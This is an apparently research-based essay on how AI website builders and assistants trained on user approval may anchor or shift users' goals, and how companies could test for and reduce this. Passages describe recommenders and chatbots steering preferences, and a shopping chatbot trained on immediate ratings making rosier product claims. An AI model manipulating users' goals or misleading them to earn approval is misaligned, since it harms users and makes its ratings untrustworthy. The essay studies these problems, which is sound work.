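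Measuring susceptibility and selection separately requires far fewer bakers. With the invented numbers, 120 bakers in each group of the second step, plus 160 first pages from each version, would estimate the 5-point shift about as precisely as the 3,200 bakers in the fifth step. This works because a 25-point gap is much easier to detect than a 5-point one, and counting first pages requires no bakers.

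The shortcut assumes that the trained version influences bakers only through the first page. If its later replies also steer bakers away from ink drawings, the product of the two numbers will leave out that effect. The product will also be wrong if the bakers whose first page changes are unusually easy or hard to influence, as they might be if their requests were vague. A company could start with the small studies and run the large one if the product looks worrying.

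### Does recording a goal protect it?

A baker who has written down "loaves in ink, wobbly map" can go back to it and may feel a little bound by it. Asking her to write down her goal could therefore make her less likely to change it, and the test would then underestimate how much the builder changes the goals of people who never write theirs down.

Researchers can check this by asking only half of the bakers. They don't need recorded goals to measure average susceptibility, because randomly assigning the pages makes the groups alike on average at the start. The records help identify who changed, especially if some bakers moved toward ink while others moved away from it.

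Suppose susceptibility is 25 points among bakers who wrote nothing and 15 among those who recorded a goal. Detecting that 10-point difference would take about 780 bakers in each of four groups, or roughly 3,100 altogether, so the check on the method would need as many bakers as the main test.

The order of the follow-up questions matters too. *PRISM-X* showed people their own instructions for how an AI should behave, written about 22 months earlier, and asked whether these still represented their preferences. Of 530 people, 488 (92 percent) said they did. Their preferences may have been very stable, but it's also easy to agree with something you wrote. So the baker should choose between the two sites before anyone shows her the old note.

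A written goal can also be incomplete. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), one participant wrote that email addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. The participant had probably forgotten about universities. Someone comparing the written rule with the later answer could mistake this omission for a changed goal.

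### A check that found no shift

Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to a language model had changed what people wanted. They had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes about which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Other participants described their preferences in writing without talking to a model. Everyone then answered test questions on their topic.

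For each question, the researchers compared the share of people who said yes after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a description. The two shares were generally close, so the researchers concluded that the interviews had not influenced people's preferences.

The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each method on each topic. Suppose that 75 people had one of the three kinds of interview on a topic and 25 wrote a description. If about half would normally say yes to a question, the interviews would have to shift that share by roughly 32 points for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. The study could easily miss a shift as large as the bakers' 25 points on a single question, although a consistent shift across many questions would be easier to detect.

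Comparing averages also hides changes that cancel out. If the interviews made ten people stricter about stealing bread and ten more lenient, the share saying yes might not change. Li and colleagues had no answers from before the interviews, so they couldn't look for individual changes. Writing a description may also have shaped people's preferences, and the comparison would miss any effect that the writing and the interviews had in common.

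The result is mildly reassuring about being interviewed by a model, but less informative about first drafts. GPT-4 mostly asked questions, and sometimes had participants judge a made-up article or email address. It never gave them a finished piece of their own work, and it hadn't been trained to win people's approval in these interviews.

### Testing the training method

A company could also check for steering before anyone uses the system. Krueger and colleagues built two very simple "unit tests", a programmers' term for small checks on one part of a program. These examine a training method rather than a finished product. A weak system may ignore an incentive only because it can't work out how to exploit it, so the tests make exploiting it as easy as possible.

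In the prisoner's dilemma test, the program earns these points:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

A program that always defects averages −0.5 and one that always cooperates averages 0. The trained program should care only about the current round, so the training method fails if the program cooperates more often than it defects.

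In the other test, the program guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing that high adds at least 0.25 to its expected squared error now but removes the uncertainty about the first number later. A program that guesses high has changed its task to make it easier, much as a website builder might change the baker's mind.

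A company could write a similar test using the baker's numbers from the earlier example, where showing the standard page lost 0.1 points at first and gained 0.16 on each later turn. The company would run its whole training process on this toy problem, with the system set to optimize only for the current turn, and check which page the system learned to show.

The process has to include the stage where the company chooses between versions, because a similar layer of selection made Krueger and colleagues' programs fail. One selection method, population-based training, could cause failures even when it copied programs after every round, while another caused them only when it added up rewards over several rounds.

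A program can pass the simple tests and still be unsafe. Programs trained with context swapping, the researchers' remedy, mostly passed these tests but still changed readers on the toy news site. Even on the simple tests, they cooperated up to 20 percent of the time in one setting.

### Predicting shifts from past behaviour

Carroll and colleagues (2022) try to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences before its release. They train a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose, so that it can infer each person's current preferences and predict their next choice. They then let the new recommender interact with the model and track how the simulated preferences change.

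To decide which shifts to worry about, the researchers compare the result with two baselines that they consider fairly safe: the preferences people started with, and the preferences they would have developed if a recommender had shown them random items. The researchers call changes of the second kind natural shifts. They ask how much people would value their chosen items under each baseline. They can then train a recommender on the total of all three scores, which penalises it for moving people far from either baseline.

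They tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew:

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by starting preferences | Value by natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty looks best if we judge it only by what people want after using it. Its choices were worth almost nothing by the preferences people started with. The penalty fixed most of this. The total was also higher with the penalty, which isn't surprising because the researchers trained the recommender to raise that total. They call the loss of engagement slight, but it was about 30 percent (from 7.49 to 5.28), which a company would certainly notice.

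The researchers calculated these figures as if they knew exactly how people's preferences change. Using their trained model instead, they estimated the unpenalised long-term recommender's total at 8.91 rather than 6.33. The model still ranked that recommender below the penalised one, so the method may be better for choosing between systems than for measuring a 5-point shift.

The researchers simulated the users and set up the experiment so that a long-term recommender would have a reason to change them. The method also needs a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and records from a variety of recommenders. It would be harder to apply to website builders, because a baker using one types requests and edits a page rather than choosing from a list. A random website would also be a poor baseline, and the model before it was trained for user satisfaction would probably be a better one. The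 other baseline, the baker's starting preferences, would penalise changes that came from her discovering what she likes.

### Why simulated users rarely get anchored

Companies often test AI agents on language models that play the user, which would cost much less than using 3,200 bakers. But a simulated user with a fixed goal can't be anchored, because its goal stays the same even if it accepts a page that doesn't fit that goal.

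In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) replayed real sessions in which people had built things like apps and games with AI agents. For each session, a model read the finished conversation and wrote a profile of what the user wanted. Another model then played that user in a conversation with a new agent.

One real user setting up a voice assistant asked for a female voice and accepted the Colombian one the agent chose. After some problems with it, the user asked for a Mexican voice and slightly faster speech. The simulated user asked for a specific Mexican voice and faster speech the first time the subject came up. Another simulated user named a Kenyan housing app "homezoo" and specified its backend and hosting in its first answer, although the real user had made these decisions over several turns.

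The simulated users had skipped the stage where a first output might have influenced them. These are individual examples, but we would expect them from profiles based on the whole conversation.

Such a profile can also record the AI's choice as the user's goal. A third real user asked for accurate speech models that could run on an ordinary processor. The agent picked two models, and the profile listed both as requirements. If the same thing happened to the baker, her profile would list three boxes under a big photograph as something she had always wanted.

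Zhou, Hsu and colleagues count a major change of goal as a failure by the simulator. In one session, a real user was planning a YouTube channel and liked the idea of "Alternate History and Future Worlds". The simulated user chose "Digital Mysteries and Internet Systems Explained" instead, and lost marks. Both seem to have been picking from ideas the AI had offered. Penalising the different choice makes sense when testing whether a simulator is faithful to a particular person. Researchers testing for steering would want to measure how the AI's ideas affected the user's choice.

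Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, prove a more general version of the problem. In their example, a shopper makes a vague request, and an agent shows one of two products. One sells 80 percent of the time it is shown, and the other 20 percent. An old agent showed each product equally often, so half of its shoppers bought something. If the simulator's input already specifies which shoppers will buy, it will keep reporting sales to half of them, even when a new agent always shows the better-selling product and should sell to 80 percent.

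The same thing would happen with the bakers, 50 percent of whom ended up wanting a standard page under the older website builder. A simulator that labels half of its bakers as wanting one from the start would still report 50 percent for the newer version, missing the whole 5-point shift.

As remedies, Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest using only traits that users had before the conversation, or updating the user's state at each turn based on the conversation so far. That state could include a changing goal. But old conversations record what bakers asked for, not everything they wanted, so researchers would still need real bakers to find out how much the goal should change.

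Some simulated users have goals that develop. In *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user may start out wanting a poem about an animal, see one about a dog, and realise that it wants one about a pet, then more specifically a cat. The researchers build this path in advance from a finished piece of work. They acknowledge that the assistant can reveal only what the user was already inclined to want, and that the user never abandons a goal. The simulator can therefore model how users discover their goals, but not how an assistant's outputs anchor them.

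Two other simulators have a similar limit. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the user's requests change from turn to turn but always end at a goal the researchers chose beforehand. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) describes simulated users who gradually work out what they want, but their target is also fixed.

Other researchers train or test simulators to resist suggestions. In one test in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), the assistant refuses a request and suggests something else, and the test checks whether the simulated user repeats the original request. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) rewards a simulator for covering the parts of a preset goal. Keeping simulators on task helps when checking whether an assistant can do a job, since a simulator that forgets half the job would make the assistant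 look bad. But it also removes the behaviour that a test for steering needs, which is changing goals in response to the assistant's suggestions.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* that real people change plans, lose focus and give up, while simulators tend to carry on. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The AI agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators, which were more cooperative and gave more information at the start. The people in this study were playing customers with assigned goals, so matching their behaviour wouldn't make a simulator suitable for detecting anchoring.

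### What companies and outsiders can see

A company's logs record what people asked for, what they got and what they kept. They might show that bakers' requests drift toward the first page, but not whether the bakers changed their goals, settled for what they got or gave up on the tool. They also leave out wishes that users never typed, like those some students voiced while building sites with Lovable.

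Logs are better for measuring selection. A company can run the same past requests through two versions of its model and count how often each version produces a standard page first. It may also find bakers who typed nearly the same request and got different first pages by chance, which is close to random assignment. But such cases may be rare where the system's defaults are strongest. Richter and Papadakis found that models often filled gaps in a description the same way every time.

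Companies could also add the final choice between two sites to the tests they already run on updates. They would have to include people who stopped using the product. Suppose 50 of 100 bakers want ink and the other 50 want a standard page. If 20 bakers who want ink leave, the share of remaining bakers who want a standard page rises from 50 to 62.5 percent, even though nobody's goal has changed.

An outside auditor could measure susceptibility without the company's help by recruiting bakers and randomly assigning their first pages. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how researchers can use a browser extension to intercept a feed and change it before the user sees it. This would be harder with a website builder, because the baker needs to keep editing the page. It might be simpler to make both pages in the builder beforehand and start each baker on one.

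Selection is harder to study from outside the company. An auditor can send the same requests to two public versions of a builder, but the company has probably changed many things between them. To isolate the effect of satisfaction training, the auditor would need two models that differ only in that training, and a sample of real requests to try on both. Without those models, the auditor might show that a builder moves bakers toward standard pages, but not whether training on their approval was the cause. Records of the versions the company tested and rejected would help show whether its choice of version introduced the steering. The auditor would also need a way to contact users, including those who had left.

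## What helps users keep hold of their own goals?

If a test showed that a website builder was moving bakers toward standard pages, the company could change what bakers see and do before and after the first page appears, or change how it trains and measures the model. Each remedy has a drawback, usually that it takes more of the user's time or the company's money.

### Showing the assumptions first

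The Proactive Co-Creator is an experimental Google DeepMind tool for making images, stories and videos. Its makers, Wang and Pushkarna, argue in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) that people anchor on the first polished result. The tool therefore lets users correct its interpretation of a request before it generates anything.

In their example, someone asks for a cat hosting a party for its bunny friends. The tool draws a diagram of the scene's contents, with solid borders around things the user mentioned, such as the cat, and dashed borders around things the tool added, such as a patio. The user can change or delete any of them. The tool also asks three questions, each with three to five possible answers and a "You Decide" button, and lists its choices of lighting, camera angle and style. It shows the user's prompt beside the rewritten version. If the baker's website builder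 worked this way, the three boxes would have dashed borders, so she could see that they weren't her idea.

Wang and Pushkarna tested the tool with eight people from their own institution, most of whom worked in AI research or engineering. After a ten-minute demonstration, the participants spent half an hour making whatever they liked. They then rated the tool's effect on a scale where 1 meant diminished, 3 no change and 5 increased. Their sense of agency averaged 4.09 and their sense of control 3.89. Ownership averaged 3.22, with wide disagreement, and willingness to claim authorship averaged 2.75.

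The study had no control group, so participants compared the tool with their usual ones from memory. They were also rating their colleagues' work, and the researchers told them the purpose of the study just before the survey. Even without those problems, feeling in control is weak evidence that people kept their goals, as the autocomplete experiments showed.

The comments are more useful than the ratings. One designer said the questions raised things they hadn't thought through, which sounds like discovery. Another participant chose from the offered options at every step and by the end did not know whether the result was "what I wanted in the first place".

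Offering people options can also anchor them. If the builder asks the baker whether her photograph should go across the top, down the side or behind the text, every answer includes a photograph. Asking what customers should notice first would leave her free to choose ink drawings of loaves, but that question is harder, and she would be answering it before seeing anything that might change her mind. This remedy takes the baker time and effort, and the company pays for the extra model calls behind each diagram and set of questions.

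### Questions or suggestions?

*Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026) compared assistants that ask questions with assistants that make suggestions. In the first experiment, 486 people in the UK thought of new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. Some worked alone and some had an ordinary chatbot. The others wrote down their own idea before the AI rewrote it, suggested changes to it, or asked questions about it. All the assistants used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

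Four innovation specialists from a carmaker rated the ideas. The researchers measured diversity by how far each idea's embedding was from the average for its group.

| | Quality | Diversity | Ownership (1 to 7) | Mental effort (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| AI rewrites the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
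| AI makes suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| AI asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |

Questions improved quality over working alone, while suggestions made no clear difference. Working with questions took users more effort than letting the AI rewrite the idea, but not much more than working alone. The question-led assistant also gave people facts about the car parts and analogies from other fields, so the questions may not account for all of the improvement.

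The researchers also used the ideas people wrote at the start to measure which way each idea moved. Rewriting brought ideas 0.09 closer to the average of the group's first ideas, and suggestions brought them 0.03 closer. Questions moved them 0.07 further away.

An idea can become more unusual while moving away from what its author first had in mind. One participant initially proposed using car cameras for video calls. After the question-led assistant pointed out that the cameras could see in low light and infrared, the participant turned the idea into a way of detecting threats. This could be a discovery, or the assistant's fact could have led the participant away from their original goal, and nobody asked which idea the participant would rather have kept.

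In the second experiment, 640 people invented products costing less than £40 for university students. Again, questions improved quality but suggestions did not. This time, though, suggestions preserved more variety than questions. Compared with a single AI rewrite, suggestions raised diversity by 1.04 standard deviations and questions by 0.39. Maier and colleagues say the experiment replicated all their key findings, but whether suggestions narrow people's ideas seems to depend on the task.

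### When is a question worth its cost?

An AI system that asked about everything would tire its users. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for deciding when to ask. The system lists several things the user might want and weighs each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and estimates how much knowing the answer would improve its work, which is the value of information. The system asks only if the expected result, minus the user's effort in reading and answering the question, is better than the expected result of going ahead without asking.

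Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baker's two sentences leave a 60 percent chance that she wants a standard page and a 40 percent chance that she wants a hand-drawn one. The system can make either well. The right page is worth 1 point and the wrong page is worth nothing. Asking her a question would reveal which one she wants, but her effort in answering would subtract 0.1 points.

- Ask first: 1 − 0.1 = 0.90
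- Show the standard page: 0.60

The question is worth asking, but it would be a nuisance if the system were already 95 percent sure that she wanted a standard page, because going ahead would then score 0.95.

Now suppose she can correct a wrong page, but doing so takes 0.15 off the score. Showing the standard page then scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.94, so the system should show it and let her correct it if it is wrong. The proposed method makes this adjustment. In a question-answering test, it asked less when simulated users could correct its answers, and those users had to clarify less overall. The other methods in the comparison did not adapt in this way.

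The adjustment has a serious weakness if first outputs anchor people, because a baker who has been won over won't send a correction. Suppose the standard page wins over 40 percent of the bakers who wanted a drawn one:

| | Ask first | Show the standard page |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections possible | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Everyone with the wrong page corrects it | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 40% are won over, judged by their original goal | 0.90 | 0.80 |
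| 40% are won over, judged by their new goal | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Asking is again best when judged by the bakers' original goals, but showing the page looks even better than before when judged by their new goals, because the bakers who now prefer the page don't have to correct it. A system using this method would need an estimate of how often its first output changes what people want, and the method can't include one because it treats the user's intent as fixed.

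In simulated cooking tasks where users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, the method satisfied 56 to 59 percent of those preferences when it could draw on examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Giving ordinary reasoning models more time to think generally made them ask fewer questions, so greater capability alone may not be enough to uncover what users want.

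Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method only on simulated users, who cannot be anchored or annoyed. The method spares real users needless questions, but the company has to pay to simulate answers each time the system decides whether to ask.

### Several designs, a count of lookalikes and a little friction

After their study of student websites, Boussioux and colleagues proposed three more changes to website builders, none of which they tested.

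One proposal is to show users several designs in clearly different styles. Dow and colleagues (2010) reported that designers produced more varied work when they developed several versions side by side, though that study long predates today's generative tools. The closest evidence with AI is less encouraging. In Doshi and Hauser's study, writers who could request five AI ideas still produced stories more similar to one another than writers without AI did. But they saw the ideas one at a time, and the ideas were not deliberately made different.

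Showing the baker a drawn site, a photographic one and a page of lettering together should at least stop the standard page from being her only point of comparison. Three versions of the same template wouldn't do this. The company has to pay for several pages instead of one, and she has to spend time comparing them. If the tool draws badly, the drawn site may also put her off an idea that a human illustrator could have carried out well.

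The second proposal is to tell users how common their design is, for example by showing how many similar layouts the builder made that week. Mikeda notes that current interfaces don't help people judge whether someone else would get essentially the same result.

In *Seeing the Hivemind*, Khan and Wester (2026) tested a display of this kind for AI writing. Their system generates 12 responses to a prompt, plots them on a map by meaning and shades the crowded area yellow. A slider pushes new responses away from that area. The researchers showed 16 people the map and, before explaining it, asked what the yellow area meant. Four understood that it marked similar responses, and six thought it marked the best ones.

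A baker who made that mistake would choose the most common page. Khan and Wester suggest that a plain label saying "common" might prevent this, but they haven't tested one. Their participants rated finished texts rather than writing with the tool, so the study can't show whether the display changes what people want. The display also needs 12 extra responses for each prompt, which the company would have to pay for. Even a clear label could lead a baker to reject a common page that suits her customers.

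The third proposal is deliberate friction, meaning small tasks that make people stop and think. Before getting a page, the baker might have to choose a colour palette, supply a picture she likes or say what the site should *not* look like. In the recorded building sessions, students spent 73 of the 119 minutes of generation time watching the system work. Boussioux and colleagues argue that builders could use this time for such tasks without slowing anyone down.

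That works for comparing designs or preparing the next request, but not for the first page, because the builder has already started on it without the baker's answers while she waits. Questions that shape the first page will therefore make her wait longer for it. Qin and colleagues' test of thinking before using AI gives limited support for this kind of friction.

### Would people choose the help they need?

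A company might avoid annoying anyone by letting users choose in the settings how often the builder asks them questions, but people may be poor judges of when they want help. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people who handled email at work read descriptions of emails in pairs and made 750 choices about which one they would rather have AI draft. The 16 emails varied in how urgent they were, how much effort a reply needed, how important the sender was and whether the request was routine.

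People tended to want help with emails that took more effort to write (a correlation of 0.60 across the 16 emails), while urgency made no difference overall. But when the researchers asked them afterwards what had mattered, they ranked urgency first on average.

The researchers then built simple rules to predict the choices. The rule based on what people said mattered was right 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 58.9 percent for one that weighted all four factors equally and 61.3 percent for one based on people's behaviour.

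Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a complete inversion of people's preferences. Urgency and effort had nearly the same average rank, 2.06 and 2.18, but the rule for stated preferences gave urgency 40 percent of the weight and effort 30 percent. The gap between that rule and the behavioural one is 27 choices out of 750, and the behavioural weights seem to come from the same choices they were then used to predict. The emails were also imaginary. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on a settings page alone. The baker might switch off questions because she is in a hurry, even though how much of the site she has left undecided matters more.

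The researchers instead recommend learning from what users do, such as which suggestions they accept. But this is an unreliable measure of whether users are keeping their own goals, too. If a baker skips the questions and keeps the page, we can't tell from the logs whether she didn't need the questions or became anchored because she skipped them.

A company could learn more by randomly choosing some of the bakers who had turned questions off and occasionally asking them one anyway. Later, it could ask both these bakers and the ones it left alone to choose between two finished sites, and compare their choices. The questions would irritate some bakers, so the company should get their agreement first.

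### Rating the work after using it

A shopper who rates a chatbot before a television arrives is partly rating its prediction about the television, so the chatbot can earn a better rating by making that prediction rosier. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this incentive by collecting feedback after raters had learned how the purchase turned out.

Researchers trained one shopping chatbot on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings. Waiting for real purchases would have been slow and costly, so a language model played the shoppers, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. The simulated outcome did not depend on the chatbot's claims about the product, so a false claim would not earn a better hindsight rating.

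The researchers then tested both chatbots on 200 real people, each of whom had a requirement such as 8K resolution. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and they could return it. Afterward, all participants rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
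| Rating straight after the decision, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The value of a decision was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on its price. A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

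But the researchers had assigned the requirements, so a shopper who ended up without 8K resolution knew something had gone wrong. A baker whose goal has been anchored may be as happy with her standard page after a month as she was at first. Hindsight feedback would help her more if that anchored goal had faded, or if her customers couldn't find the opening hours.

Waiting longer to judge a design may also be fairer to unusual ones. In the student sessions, builders typically gave their first spoken judgment 67 seconds after sending a prompt, while a business may use its site for years. Boussioux and colleagues cite research on cars which found that typical designs sell better, but that unusual ones become more appealing as people see them more often.

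The company has to do most of the work that hindsight feedback requires. Real outcomes take time, and many users won't come back to rate them. Simulating outcomes is quick, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss complicated chains of cause and effect. For a bakery website, the simulation would have to predict whether customers come and whether the baker still wishes she had ink drawings of loaves.

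### Using the goal recorded at the start

The company behind an AI website builder could ask a baker what she wants before showing her the first page, then check whether the finished site matches. This gives it a record of her original goal, which a rating given at the end lacks. But training the builder only to match her first answer would penalise it when she discovers that she wants something else.

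The record would work better as a warning. If a new version of the builder raises satisfaction but produces fewer sites that match what people first asked for, the company should find out why before launching it. The company could also track whether the user or the builder introduced each feature, as the Proactive Co-Creator does with its solid and dashed borders. Then, if the baker says she wants three boxes, the company could tell whether she had asked for them before the builder drew them.

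This takes the baker a minute or two, and the company may have to give up a version that its users like. No known study has tried it with a generative system. The closest work is Carroll and colleagues' penalty on induced preference shifts, which they tested only on simulated users.

### Paying for questions without overpaying

Training also has to reward clarifying questions correctly. Cursor's Composer learned to ask too many, while Meta's thumbs-up model undervalued them. Wang and Pushkarna want future training to reward these questions, but a flat bonus would again lead models to ask too many.

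In the baker's example, a system that is 95 percent sure what she wants should go ahead without asking, because going ahead scores 0.95 and asking scores 0.90. With a bonus of 0.1 for every question, asking would score 1.00, and the system would question her unnecessarily. If it instead lost 0.1 for each question and got no credit for the page that followed, it would never ask.

A sensible rule is to penalize the system for the user's effort and reward it fully for the finished work. It would then ask a question when it was less than 90 percent sure and otherwise go ahead. Users would still get some unnecessary questions, and the company would have to follow each project to the end instead of scoring one reply at a time.

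The rule also depends on how the company judges the finished work. If it uses a thumbs-up, bakers who came to prefer the standard page after seeing it count as successes. Showing that page first then scores 0.96, compared with 0.90 for asking, so the builder learns to stop asking.
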